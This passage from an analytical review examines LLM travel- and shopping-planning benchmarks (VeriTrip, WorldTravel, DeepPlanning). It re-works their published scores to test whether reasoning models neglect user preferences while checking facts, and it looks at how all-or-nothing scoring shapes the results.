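| o3 | 46.8 → 53.4 | 55.4 → 27.6 | 87.8 → 82.5 | 25 → 31 |
| o4-mini | 40.2 → 49.0 | 50.8 → 21.9 | 85.5 → 76.2 | 12 → 19 |
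| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.8 → 44.9 | 48.5 → 22.4 | 77.6 → 75.4 | 11 → 14 |

FR rose for every model, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and PFR fell for every model, by an average of 20.1.

### The researchers' explanation

VeriTrip proposes a common cause for the two trends. It argues that on simple queries, agents search little and fill in details from memory, often wrongly. Complex queries force them to search more, and their facts become more accurate. But confirming that a hotel exists and what it costs leaves an agent with less capacity to check whether the hotel has the kind of room the user wanted, so the resulting plan can have accurate details and still not meet the user's request.

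PFR fell by an average of 27.6 points for the three thinking models, compared with 17.3 for the other eight. The researchers attribute the larger drop to "process over-fixation", in which the thinking models' structured reasoning concentrates on fact-checking and neglects global constraints.

The idea is plausible because every search adds text to the model's input, and after thirty searches the user's request is a small part of that input. Bui and colleagues suspected something similar when their sequential agent went further over budget as the trip went on.

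### The preferences are mostly local

PFR is a strange measure of whether an agent neglects global constraints, because the preferences it covers are mostly local. A program can check the room type from the hotel booking and the mode of transport from the train or flight. A must-see museum is either in the plan or not. The micro pass rate covers the global conditions, such as the budget and the order of arrivals and activities.

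The micro pass rate fell much less than PFR, and by similar amounts in the two groups (5.6 points for the thinking models and 4.5 for the others). The similarity suggests that thinking models don't neglect global constraints more than other models do, but the evidence is weak because the micro pass rate averages 14 conditions. If an agent's success on the budget dropped from 90% to 30% and nothing else changed, its micro pass rate would fall by only 4.3 points.

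VeriTrip also measures how much further each plan makes the user travel than the shortest route between the same places, which is another global property. The excess grew by about 35 km per stop for the thinking models and 30 km for the others. The difference between the groups is small, and this comparison is more useful than the distances themselves, which look implausibly large for city trips.

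The agents also got many facts wrong. The highest FR in the table is 68.6%, so almost a third of the checked details were wrong even in the best case. On complex queries, the thinking models had an average FR of 49%, compared with 53% for the others. Every model's micro pass rate was at least 13 points higher than its FR in both tiers, so an agent on VeriTrip was more likely to satisfy a given constraint than to get a given fact right.

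### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Complex queries contain more preferences, so a plan has more chances to fail. The paper describes PFR as a proportion of plans and gives no formula, but the natural reading is that a plan counts only if it satisfies every preference. The p^k rule then applies. (If PFR were instead the average share of preferences satisfied, adding more of them would not lower it automatically.)

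Complex queries have roughly twice as many preferences as simple ones. The instructions for generating the queries asked for two or three preferences in the easy tier and more than four in the hard one. Suppose a simple query has m preferences and the agent satisfies each independently with probability p. Then:

simple PFR = p^m

expected complex PFR = p^(2m) = (simple PFR)²

For o3, this gives 0.554², or 31%, and the actual figure was 28%. For GPT-4o, it gives 20%, and the actual figure was 33%. Across the three thinking models, the expected fall averages 24.9 points and the actual fall averages 27.6. For the other eight models, the averages are 23.4 and 17.3 points.

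On these figures, the thinking models did about as badly as multiplication predicts, while the others did better. A difference of about nine points between the groups remains. But the puzzle is mainly why the other models did better than predicted, and over-fixation in the thinking models does not explain that.

The prediction depends on the assumed ratio. o3's expected score would be 41% if complex queries had 1.5 times as many preferences as simple ones, and 23% if they had 2.5 times as many.

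It depends even more on how PFR treats queries for which an agent delivered no valid plan. For at least two models, a missing plan seems to count as a failure, although according to the paper invalid output receives no further assessment, which suggests that PFR covers only delivered plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 delivered 57 plans for the 74 complex queries. If its PFR of 50.00% covered only those plans, 28.5 of them would have satisfied the user, which is impossible, whereas half of all 74 queries is 37. GPT-4o mini's 6.76% is likewise 5 of the 74 queries, but 2.5 of the 37 plans it delivered.

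If that holds for the other models too, much of the failure on simple queries came from not delivering valid JSON, and doubling the number of preferences would not double that part. Dividing PFR by the delivery rate gives the success rate among delivered plans. The table shows the squaring rule applied to PFR and to this adjusted rate.

| Model | Published PFR, complex: expected | Actual | Delivered plans only, simple | Complex: expected | Actual |
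|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31% | 28% | 85% | 72% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 26% | 22% | 78% | 62% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 22% | 81% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 50% | 93% | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 33% | 71% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44% | 36% | 97% | 95% | 57% |

Among delivered plans, multiplication accounts for only about a third of the drop in the thinking models' scores. These models score about 30 points below the expected score, and the other models average about 13 points below it. That average excludes Qwen-VL-Max because its published PFR on simple queries (64.6%) is higher than its delivery rate (61.9%), which would be impossible if missing plans counted as failures.

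So multiplication explains either nearly all of the thinking models' fall or about a third of it, and we can't tell which from the published figures. If it explains only a third, something else also made the complex queries harder. That could be fact-checking, but it could also be the longer trips and larger groups. A family of eight has fewer suitable rooms to choose from than a couple, however the agent divides its effort between checking facts and planning.

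The samples are also small. Each model delivered about 50 plans per tier, so o3's 28-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points.

### Comparing different models

Qwen3-VL-235B, which the researchers classed as a model without thinking, had the largest fall in PFR, at 30.0 points. The two groups contain different models from different companies, and these models differ in size, training and skill with tools, as well as in whether they think before answering. Comparing the groups can't isolate the effect of thinking the way switching it on and off in one model can.

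The grouping is doubtful for two models. VeriTrip classes GPT-5 mini as a model without thinking, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the GPT-5 models available to developers are reasoning models, with effort set to medium by default and "minimal" at the lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in the group without thinking, thinks by default, though developers can turn thinking on or off, as Doshi (2025) explains in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*. VeriTrip does not specify the setting for either model. If both ran with their defaults, they belong with the thinking models. Moving them reduces the thinking group's average fall to 22.2 points and raises the other group's to 18.4, so the gap shrinks from 10.3 points to 3.9.

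If thinking models missed preferences because they focused on checking facts, we would expect them to search more or get more facts right. They made between 14 and 31 tool calls per complex query, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37. Their FR rose by 6.1 points between the tiers, compared with 5.1 for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the most on complex queries and had both the highest FR and the highest PFR, so heavy searching is at least compatible with meeting the user's preferences.

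One pattern in the results does support the researchers' claim. The models whose tool calls increased most between the tiers tended to have the largest falls in PFR, with a correlation of 0.59 across the eleven models. Without Qwen3-VL-235B, which had both the largest increase in tool calls and the largest fall in PFR, the correlation is 0.42. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that can't find what the user wants may keep searching.

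The rise in FR may not come from extra checking either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 65% of its facts right with six to eight tool calls, while Qwen3-VL-235B made 29 calls on complex queries and got 46% right. The researchers acknowledge that searching more does not guarantee accuracy.

A longer trip can also raise FR without any change in the agent's accuracy on each type of fact, because transport details make up a smaller share of the plan. Train numbers and departure times are among the details agents most often get wrong, and a trip to one city has two main journeys whether it lasts two days or seven. Suppose an agent gets 30% of transport details right and 55% of the rest. A short plan with 20 of each has an FR of 42.5%, while a longer plan with 20 transport details and 60 others has an FR of 48.8%. That six-point rise is about the same as the average increase in VeriTrip, though the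 true mix of facts could be quite different.

### Recognising the place in the photograph

The researchers' second line of evidence is an experiment on three models, none of which they classed as thinking models. In one version, the agent had to identify the place in the photograph using image search. In another, the query named the place. The agent, tools and trips were otherwise the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between simple and complex queries. The macro pass rate here is the share of plans that satisfy all 14 constraints.

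| Model | Place | FR | PFR | Micro pass rate | Macro pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Named | 52.6% | 63.2% | 85.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Photograph | 56.1% | 42.5% | 84.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Named | 47.9% | 46.2% | 75.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Photograph | 47.3% | 17.5% | 73.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Named | 46.6% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Photograph | 50.4% | 55.4% | 76.9% | 14.1% |

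VeriTrip concludes that identifying the place takes up reasoning capacity, which lowers PFR, and that the uncertainty makes the agent look things up, which raises FR.

Misidentified photographs are a simpler explanation for the fall in PFR. A plan must include every attraction the user asked to see, and the photograph shows one of them. An agent that misidentifies the place will probably leave it out and fail that preference, even if it has capacity to spare. If GPT-4o recognised the place in about two thirds of the queries and otherwise satisfied preferences just as well, its PFR would fall from 63.2% to about 42%, which matches the observed result.

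In one such failure described in the paper, a user planning a trip to Boston supplied a photograph of the Griffith Observatory, which is in Los Angeles. The agent replaced it with an observation deck in Boston without mentioning the mismatch. In another, o3 received a picture of Wudaoying Hutong, a particular alley in Beijing, and suggested visiting "hutongs" in general.

The rise in FR is not secure either. GPT-4o's 56.1% appears again in a later experiment on misleading web pages, as the score after the researchers removed those pages from the sandbox. With the pages left in, which is the normal condition, the later table gives 52.65%, almost identical to the 52.60% that GPT-4o scored when the query named the place. GPT-4o mini's FR fell slightly with the photograph, so the only remaining rise is Qwen-VL-Max's 3.8 points.

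The experiment on misleading pages creates a different sort of uncertainty, and only one of the three models shows the same trade-off. If uncertainty made agents check more carefully at the expense of the user's preferences, adding contradictory pages should have raised FR and lowered PFR. That happened with Qwen-VL-Max, whose FR rose by 3.8 points while its PFR fell by 9.2. GPT-4o's FR fell by 3.5 points and its PFR by 5.6. GPT-4o mini's FR fell by 1.6 points, and its PFR barely changed.

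Misidentified places are a weaker explanation for the fall in the macro pass rate, which more than halved for all three models. None of the 14 constraints requires a particular attraction, so a plan with the wrong museum could still satisfy all of them. The drop in valid output is also too small to explain the fall for GPT-4o and Qwen-VL-Max, whose delivery rates went from 80% to 73% and from 77% to 72%. The fall in the macro pass rate is probably the paper's best evidence that extra work on one part of a task harms the rest, but it doesn't show whether thinking models are affected more.

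### What the agents did when they failed

Over-fixation is a claim about how models spend their effort, but the researchers inferred it from final scores. A more direct test would classify the steps in each model's reasoning and compare how many checked facts with how many weighed one choice against another. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this for DeepPlanning by labelling the errors in 140 failed runs.

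The mistakes that VeriTrip describes mostly involve too little checking. When a first search failed, agents tended to stop using the tools and fill the gap from memory, even though they had been instructed to search again. One agent looked for a high-speed train, found one for the wrong date and put it in the plan anyway. The checker marked every detail of that train as wrong. VeriTrip itself describes a lack of rigorous verification, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents check facts so much that they neglect the plan.

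*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025) counted the reasoning steps that a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model took while planning treatment for 41 patients. Radiosurgery directs focused radiation at a small target, and planning it means balancing the dose to the target against the dose to healthy tissue nearby. The reasoning model checked its proposals in advance 457 times, against 0 for the other model. But it also weighed trade-offs 609 times, against 7, and worked through the likely effects of a change 1,888 times, against 58.

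In that experiment, checking and weighing trade-offs increased together. The counts are limited evidence, since a model that writes more reasoning will produce more of every kind of step. Treatment planning also involves little of the web searching that VeriTrip's agents had to do. Still, counts like these could show over-fixation, and here the model did more of both.

### Giving the agent its facts

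If looking for facts crowds out planning, an agent should plan better when it is given the facts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldTravel* by comparing how well each model planned with and without the facts supplied.

The VeriTrip benchmark has 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Most of the difficulty is in the timing. A plan counts as feasible if it uses available entry slots, respects opening hours, and leaves enough time for each visit, travel and queues. The researchers blocked some slots so that choices would affect one another, often leaving only one itinerary that works. Five people with graduate-level education produced feasible plans for 78% of a sample of 30 tasks.

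The researchers chose the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments, which had five each. The models first looked up the slots, opening hours and travel times through tools that returned text. They then tried the same tasks with all of this information in the prompt.

| Model | Feasible plans, agent looks up the facts | Feasible plans, facts supplied | Timing constraints violated |
|---|---|---|---|
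| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 18.2% → 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 32.3% → 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 38.6% → 34.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 38.9% → 33.7% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 37.2% → 33.1% |

The five models produced 27 feasible plans in total when they looked up the facts and 26 when they were given them. Four of the five still violated fewer individual constraints when given the facts, so the information did help a little.

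This result counts against the idea that looking up facts prevents agents from planning well, at least on tightly scheduled trips. The idea could still hold for VeriTrip, where agents have to search much more, through thousands of contradictory pages. WorldTravel's text tools return organised descriptions, so removing the lookups saved agents less work. Thirty tasks are also too few to detect a small benefit.

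In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues reduced the workload by telling the models to ignore prices and hotel choice and concentrate on timing. Across all 150 tasks, the share of feasible plans rose from 32.7% to 33.3% for GPT-5.2, from 16.7% to 20.0% for GPT-5.1, from 14.7% to 17.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 8.7% to 18.0% for Doubao 1.8 Pro. The extra demands may therefore hinder a weaker model, but removing them barely helped the strongest one.

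Reading the facts from screenshots of web pages had a larger effect. GPT-5.2 produced feasible plans 32.7% of the time when the tools returned text and 19.3% of the time when they returned screenshots. As with VeriTrip's photographs, reading images may have used up capacity, or the model may have misread some of the times, and a plan built around a sold-out slot fails in both cases.

The number of timing constraints mattered more than any of these changes. With text tools, the ten models in the main test averaged 36.3% feasible plans on tasks with six or seven timing constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. This decline is steeper than it would be if models satisfied each constraint independently with the same probability. The first figure implies a probability of about 86%, which would make the next two figures about 27% and 19%. Tasks with more constraints probably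 also leave fewer workable schedules, which would make each constraint harder to satisfy.

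## DeepPlanning: high scores on the parts, low scores on the whole

In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released DeepPlanning, a benchmark that returns to searchable databases. Agents don't have to reconcile contradictory web pages or identify photographs, but their plans need far more detail than those in TravelPlanner. A trip needs a minute-by-minute timetable with an itemised budget, and a shopping task needs the cheapest cart that meets the user's requirements. The strongest agents often get the whole trip wrong despite getting most of its parts right. Scoring whole trips instead of parts reverses the order of two leading models.

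DeepPlanning contains 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and 120 shopping tasks in English. Every task has its own sandbox, with an average of 7,708 records for a travel task and 171 for a shopping task. Zhang and colleagues collected the travel data from real services, such as the booking site Fliggy, and invented the products. Agents can reach the records only through tools and may make up to 400 tool calls per task.

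### Tasks built backwards from an answer

The researchers started each task from a solution and worked back to the request:

1. They took an outline from the database. For a trip, this was a departure city, a destination and a date. For shopping, it was a set of products with a common theme, such as clothes and shoes for a spring holiday.
2. They added requirements for the user to state, such as a flight after 07:00 or a product with a rating above 4.7.
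3. They added obstacles that the user doesn't mention and that an agent can discover only through its tools. A museum may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have two seats left for a party of four.
4. They adjusted the competing entries in the database until exactly one best solution remained.
5. A language model turned the requirements into a conversational request, and human experts checked that it was clear and that an agent could reach the solution.

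A shopping cart has to match the best solution exactly, while the trip checker accepts any itinerary that passes its tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real users' requests may differ from these synthetic ones. For example, real shoppers are often content with the second-cheapest cart.

DeepPlanning also gives agents the rules in advance. The travel instructions include a complete sample itinerary and rules such as that a meal lasts one to two hours and that travellers need at least 30 to 45 minutes to leave an airport. Not knowing the rules could explain some failures on TravelPlanner, where a model planning alone had to guess many of the commonsense ones, but it is a much weaker explanation for failures on DeepPlanning.

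An agent can copy every price correctly and still get the total wrong, because the pricing rules use different units. Trains, meals and museums are priced per person, hotels per room and night, and taxis per vehicle, with up to four passengers in each. One sample itinerary in the paper takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing for a night for 2,923 yuan, including 211 yuan for seven taxi rides. A party of five would need two taxis for every ride, which would double the taxi cost to 422 yuan at the same listed fares.

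### Why the cheapest items may not make the cheapest cart

Suppose a user needs a jacket and a pair of shoes and has a budget of 1,100 yuan. The user has one coupon, which takes 200 yuan off a cart worth at least 1,200 yuan, and can choose from two suitable jackets and two suitable pairs of shoes.

| Jacket | Shoes | Total before coupon | Amount to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 640 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
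| 590 | 640 | 1,230 | 1,030 |
| 500 | 720 | 1,220 | 1,020 |
| 590 | 720 | 1,310 | 1,110 |

The cheaper jacket and the cheaper shoes total too little to qualify for the coupon, so together they make the most expensive cart, which is also over budget. The best choice is the cheaper jacket with the more expensive shoes.

The right shoes depend on the jacket. With the 500-yuan jacket, the more expensive shoes lower the total by 120 yuan, but with the 590-yuan jacket they raise it by 80. An agent that sorts each list by price and takes the first result will fail even though it has read every price correctly.

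Tasks can also involve several coupons, some for the whole cart and others for goods from one brand. The instructions require the agent to subtract a same-brand coupon's "discounted amount" from the cart total before testing a whole-cart coupon, but "discounted amount" is ambiguous. Suppose a cart totals 1,300 yuan, including 1,000 from one brand, and the agent has one coupon for 60 yuan off every 400 from a single brand and another for 200 yuan off every 1,200 overall. If the "discounted amount" is the 60 yuan saved, 1,240 yuan remains and both coupons apply. If it is the 400 yuan of goods that earned the discount, only 900 yuan remains and the whole-cart coupon no longer applies.

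A worked example in the instructions gives 200 yuan as the maximum saving on such a cart, which fits only the second reading. An agent that chose the first reading would miscalculate for a reason mostly unrelated to planning, although it could discover the mistake by trying the coupons in the cart.

Shopping tasks have two scores. The match score is the share of products in the reference cart that the agent also chose. Case accuracy, the plan-level score, is the share of carts whose products match the reference exactly.

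### How the checker scores a trip

Qwen-Plus, a language model, converts the written itinerary into JSON. A program then runs 21 checks, divided into eight groups called dimensions.

| Dimension | Checks | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Route consistency | 3 | Last the right number of days, return to the starting city and connect the cities in between |
| Sandbox compliance | 4 | Use only hotels, attractions, restaurants and transport in the data |
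| Itinerary structure | 4 | Specify the lodging, end the day there, and include the necessary meals and attractions |
| Time feasibility | 2 | Avoid overlaps and leave enough time for transfers |
| Business hours | 3 | Visit attractions and restaurants when they are open, and avoid closure days |
| Duration | 2 | Allow a reasonable time for each attraction and meal |
| Cost calculation | 1 | Add up the costs correctly |
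| Diversity | 2 | Vary the meals and attractions |

A plan gets credit for a dimension only if it passes every check in that dimension. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement in the user's request and 0 if it misses any. None of the 21 checks compares the total cost with the user's budget, so a spending limit presumably counts as a personal requirement.

commonsense score = dimensions passed ÷ 8

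composite score = (commonsense score + personal score) ÷ 2

Case accuracy is the share of trips that are perfect on both scores.

The commonsense score is stricter than a micro pass rate, which would count the 21 checks separately. If the checks were independent and equally hard, an agent that passed 95% of them would have a commonsense score of about 88%.

Failing one commonsense dimension lowers a plan's composite score by about six percentage points, while missing one personal requirement lowers it by 50.

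A plan can therefore get a nearly perfect composite score and still fail. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) describes an itinerary that scored 93.8% but included the same attraction twice. A plan that fails one dimension gets this score, since (7/8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 93.75%. An agent that made one such mistake in every plan would average 93.8% and never produce a correct plan.

### Fewer correct parts, more correct trips

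GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting was the best model in the January paper. Its average composite score on travel was 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its trips were fully correct. Zhang and colleagues updated their leaderboard on 3 March 2026 to add Claude Opus 4.6, which had a slightly lower composite score of 83.2% but got 61.5% of trips fully correct.

If the eight dimensions and the personal score were independent, and the dimensions were equally hard, the expected results would be:

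GPT-5.2: 0.885^8 × 0.833 = 31% (actual: 35.0%)

Claude Opus 4.6: 0.861^8 × 0.803 = 24% (actual: 61.5%)

Multiplication almost fully accounts for GPT-5.2's result. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than multiplication predicts because its failures were concentrated in fewer trips.

The published averages show this without assuming independence. If we count the eight dimensions and the personal score as nine parts of a plan, GPT-5.2 failed about 109 parts, spread over 65 of 100 trips. Claude Opus 4.6 failed more parts, about 131, but in only 38 or 39 trips. Faulty trips therefore averaged 1.7 failed parts for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

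The table gives the same calculations for other models on the leaderboard.

| Model | Composite score | Fully correct trips: expected | Fully correct trips: actual | Failed parts per faulty trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 85.8% | 31% | 35.0% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 83.2% | 24% | 61.5% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (thinking off) | 81.6% | 19% | 26.3% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking on) | 75.1% | 11% | 22.7% | 2.5 |
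| GPT-5 (high) | 72.3% | 10% | 18.9% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Max (thinking on) | 62.8% | 2% | 13.8% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 2% | 5.9% | 3.2 |

All seven models did better than independence predicts, though by very different amounts. Qwen3.5-Plus was less than two points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the composite score but got fewer than half as many trips right. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same composite score, yet Qwen3-Max produced more than twice as many correct trips.

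Chance does not plausibly explain the reversal between the top two models. Each score averages four runs of every task. Even if the repeated runs and the two language versions add no information beyond the 120 trips, the 26.5-point difference is more than four times its standard error.

The expected figures are also high estimates, because they assume that an agent passes every dimension equally often. One weak dimension would lower the expected share even if the average stayed the same, so failures may cluster more than the table suggests.

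The reason Claude Opus 4.6's failures cluster so much is less clear. One early mistake may spoil several parts of a trip. Some trips are also harder than others, so a model may fail badly on the hard ones and get the rest entirely right.

A third possibility is that some runs ended without a usable plan. If such a run scores zero on all nine parts, ten such runs per 100 would account for 90 of Claude Opus 4.6's 131 failed parts. The remaining faulty trips would then have about 1.4 failed parts each, fewer than GPT-5.2's average. The published averages don't show whether a model makes several linked mistakes or occasionally fails to produce a usable plan.

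The composite score reflects the fact that GPT-5.2's faulty trips had fewer failed parts, which could matter to someone who intends to correct them. But the score cannot rank agents by how many usable plans they produce. Under the limits in Aksu's *Odds Law*, GPT-5.2's average scores are compatible with any share of correct trips from 0% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.6's with any share from 0% to 80%.

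The March leaderboard leaves out every model released since. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues published more recent results for three smaller or cheaper models, all using the ReAct method with thinking on. Sonnet 4.6 had a composite score of 70.0% and got 13.4% of trips right. Qwen3.6-27B had a higher composite score, 74.2%, but got only 10.4% of trips right, though the difference in trips is small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3.5-27B had a composite score of 68.3% and got 7.1% of trips right. The gap between the two measures was still large in these models, but the results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

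In shopping, the top two models rank in the same order on individual products and whole carts. GPT-5.2 chose 88.4% of the right products and got 61.4% of carts entirely right, compared with 85.3% and 56.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues revised several shopping tasks for the March update and corrected some wrong answers in the reference carts. DeepSeek-V3.2's case accuracy with thinking on rose from 42.5% to 54.0%, while GPT-5's fell from 44.2% to 42.1%. The January shopping scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing models. The travel scores did not change.

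### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

For the January paper, Zhang and colleagues labelled the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Eighty of the runs were from travel and 60 from shopping.

Global failures were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. They include overlapping activities, a day that starts somewhere other than where the last one ended, repeated restaurants, and carts that miss the cheapest combination of products and coupons. Violations of implicit constraints followed, with 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. In one type, the agent tried to book a flight for four people when only two tickets were left.

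Other runs failed because the agent had not looked something up. It often didn't check the travel time between two places, and it skipped more of these searches as the number of attractions grew. It also misused tools, for example by entering coordinates with the wrong precision, and ignored explicit requests, such as one for a three-star hotel.

Some errors appeared after a successful search. The agent would find a price of 100 yuan and then write 150 in the itinerary. A log of its tool calls would show that it had checked the price, but the plan would still contain a factual error.

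These numbers count errors, and a run can have several. The 80 travel runs contained at least 187 errors, or 2.3 per run, from the global and implicit categories alone. That is broadly consistent with the 2.5 failed parts per faulty trip in the table above, although the two counts use different units.

The prevalence of global errors does not show that the model is worse at global constraints than at local ones, because a plan contains many more opportunities for some errors than for others. The sample two-day trip to Nanjing has 28 timetable entries and 26 points at which one entry has to fit the next on the same day, but only one hotel that could have the wrong star rating. A model equally reliable on every condition would therefore make more timing errors than hotel errors. TravelPlanner's separate pass rates are better evidence, since the budget and the minimum stay had the lowest rates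 when agents received the facts.

Telling the categories apart also takes judgement. Scheduling a museum visit on a day when the museum is closed violates an implicit constraint. But moving the visit to the next day may displace lunch and make the traveller miss a train, and an agent may have kept the original day because it could not make the rest of the plan fit.

The researchers labelled runs from only one model, and the mix of errors may differ in others. GPT-5.2's faulty trips have fewer failed parts each, so a larger share of their errors might be isolated slips.

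### Longer trips and linked purchases

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast on trips of two to seven days, and composite scores fell as the trips got longer. They explain that agents have to gather and combine more information for longer trips, and that a small early mistake can affect later days.

The scoring would make scores fall on longer trips even if mistakes never spread. Every trip is scored on eight commonsense dimensions, and each dimension covers more activities when the trip is longer. A single dinner scheduled after closing time fails the business hours dimension for the whole trip. If an agent has an independent 97% chance of getting business hours right each day, it will pass this dimension on 94% of two-day trips and 81% of seven-day trips.

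Shopping provides slightly better evidence of trouble with combinations. The tasks have three levels of difficulty: the first is mostly finding the right products, the second adds conditions such as price ranges, and the third adds coupons. Case accuracy for the same three models fell with each level. The shopping tasks add constraints that link one purchase to another, whereas longer trips also add more of the same activities. Still, each level increases the number of constraints as well as changing their type, so part of the decline comes from having more chances to fail.

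### More tool calls went with better plans

On DeepPlanning's travel tasks, the models that made more tool calls generally had higher composite scores. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip, compared with 73 for Claude Opus 4.5, and had the best composite score and more correct trips than any other model in the January paper. VeriTrip proposes that checking facts leaves an agent with less capacity to plan, but if that were the main problem, we would expect the models that look up the most to produce worse plans.

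Many of these calls are part of planning. An agent can't look up a taxi ride until it has picked two places to consider, and the result shows whether they fit together in the schedule. A hotel and six attractions form 21 pairs, so an agent comparing routes may need many lookups. Checking the price of a museum ticket is closer to the pure fact-checking that VeriTrip describes, but the total number of calls includes both kinds.

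The order of the calls may matter too. GPT-5.1 tended to request many lookups at once, while GPT-5.2 worked step by step, took nearly ten times as many turns, and scored 12.7% better. An agent that reads each result before choosing the next search can adjust its plan, but GPT-5.2 is also newer and may simply be better at planning.

These comparisons are all between different models, so they do not show that making an agent search more would improve its plans. A more capable model may both search more thoroughly and combine its choices better. DeepPlanning also plots tool calls against the composite score, which is a poor guide to the number of correct trips. The results are evidence against a simple trade-off between checking and planning, but they leave open whether too much searching can harm a particular agent. With Claude Opus 4.5, turning thinking on improved the plans while slightly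 reducing the average number of tool calls, from 79.5 to 72.9.

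## Experiments that switch a model's reasoning on and off

VeriTrip's evidence about reasoning came from comparing different models. Many recent models have a switch for reasoning, so researchers can make a cleaner comparison by running the same model on the same tasks with reasoning off and on. If reasoning makes an agent neglect the plan as a whole, turning it on should reduce the number of plans that meet every requirement.

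### Travel plans with thinking off and on

On DeepPlanning, thinking mostly had the opposite effect. The table covers the seven models that the March 2026 leaderboard from Zhang and colleagues lists both with and without thinking. Each cell gives the result with thinking off, then on. The personal score is the share of trips that meet everything the user asked for.

| Model | Commonsense score (%) | Personal score (%) | Fully correct trips (%) | Fully correct carts (%) |
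|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3 → 88.5 | 29.9 → 83.3 | 0.4 → 35.0 | 13.1 → 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.5 → 79.3 | 58.8 → 70.9 | 6.7 → 22.7 | 46.0 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 36.7 → 64.0 | 30.7 → 61.7 | 0.8 → 13.8 | 30.1 → 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.4 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 58.4 | 1.1 → 7.6 | 31.0 → 46.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39.6 → 57.1 | 19.7 → 37.7 | 0.0 → 2.7 | 10.4 → 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4 → 47.4 | 12.1 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 38.0 → 54.0 |
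| Qwen3.5-Plus | 83.6 → 76.8 | 79.9 → 75.4 | 26.3 → 25.0 | 48.9 → 46.7 |

The personal score is DeepPlanning's closest equivalent to VeriTrip's preference score, which fell furthest for thinking models. Here, the personal score rose with thinking on for six of the seven models. The January paper by Zhang and colleagues compares three more models (GLM-4.7, Qwen-Plus and Seed-1.8) with thinking on and off, and their personal scores also rose with thinking on, by 9 to 22 points. These increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking makes agents neglect what the user wanted.

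Thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's composite score on travel by 16.5 points, yet only 0.7% of its trips were fully correct. All-or-nothing scoring is enough to explain this, without assuming that thinking improves only the parts of a plan. With thinking on, the model passed an average of 3.8 of the eight commonsense dimensions, up from 3.0, so a typical trip still failed four of them. In shopping, it started from a much higher level, with 76% of the right products in its carts, and thinking raised the share of fully correct carts by 16 points.

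Qwen3.5-Plus is the only real exception. With thinking on, its share of correct trips fell by only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 120 tasks, but its scores on the parts fell further. If we again count the eight dimensions and the personal score as nine parts, its faulty trips averaged 2.1 failed parts with thinking off and 2.8 with it on. Runs that ended without a usable plan or early mistakes that led to later ones could produce this pattern.

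GPT-5.2 improved the most, but part of its gain may reflect a poor starting point. With reasoning off, it completed a surprisingly low 13.1% of carts correctly, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because OpenAI put little effort into that mode. The runs with reasoning on used each model's maximum reasoning effort, so they provide little evidence about the effect of moderate reasoning.

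With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer tool calls per trip and needed fewer turns, 12.5 instead of 16.9. It therefore made more calls per turn, about 5.8 instead of 4.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that planning ahead helped it avoid some trial and error.

The commonsense and personal scores both mix local constraints with global ones, so they can't show which constraints thinking helped with. A writing benchmark gives more detailed evidence.

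### Counting across an answer and getting the exact form right

IFEval contains 541 writing requests with conditions of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and a program checks each condition. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on IFEval with thinking off and on. The weights and requests were the same in both modes, and the program checked only the final answer. The models always chose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness between runs.

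Turning on thinking slightly reduced the share of requests in which a Qwen3 model met every condition, by between 0.55 percentage points (the 14B model) and 3.52 percentage points (the 1.7B model). But between 10% and 20% of requests changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. For Qwen3-8B, 5.2% of requests passed only with thinking, and 6.5% passed only without it.

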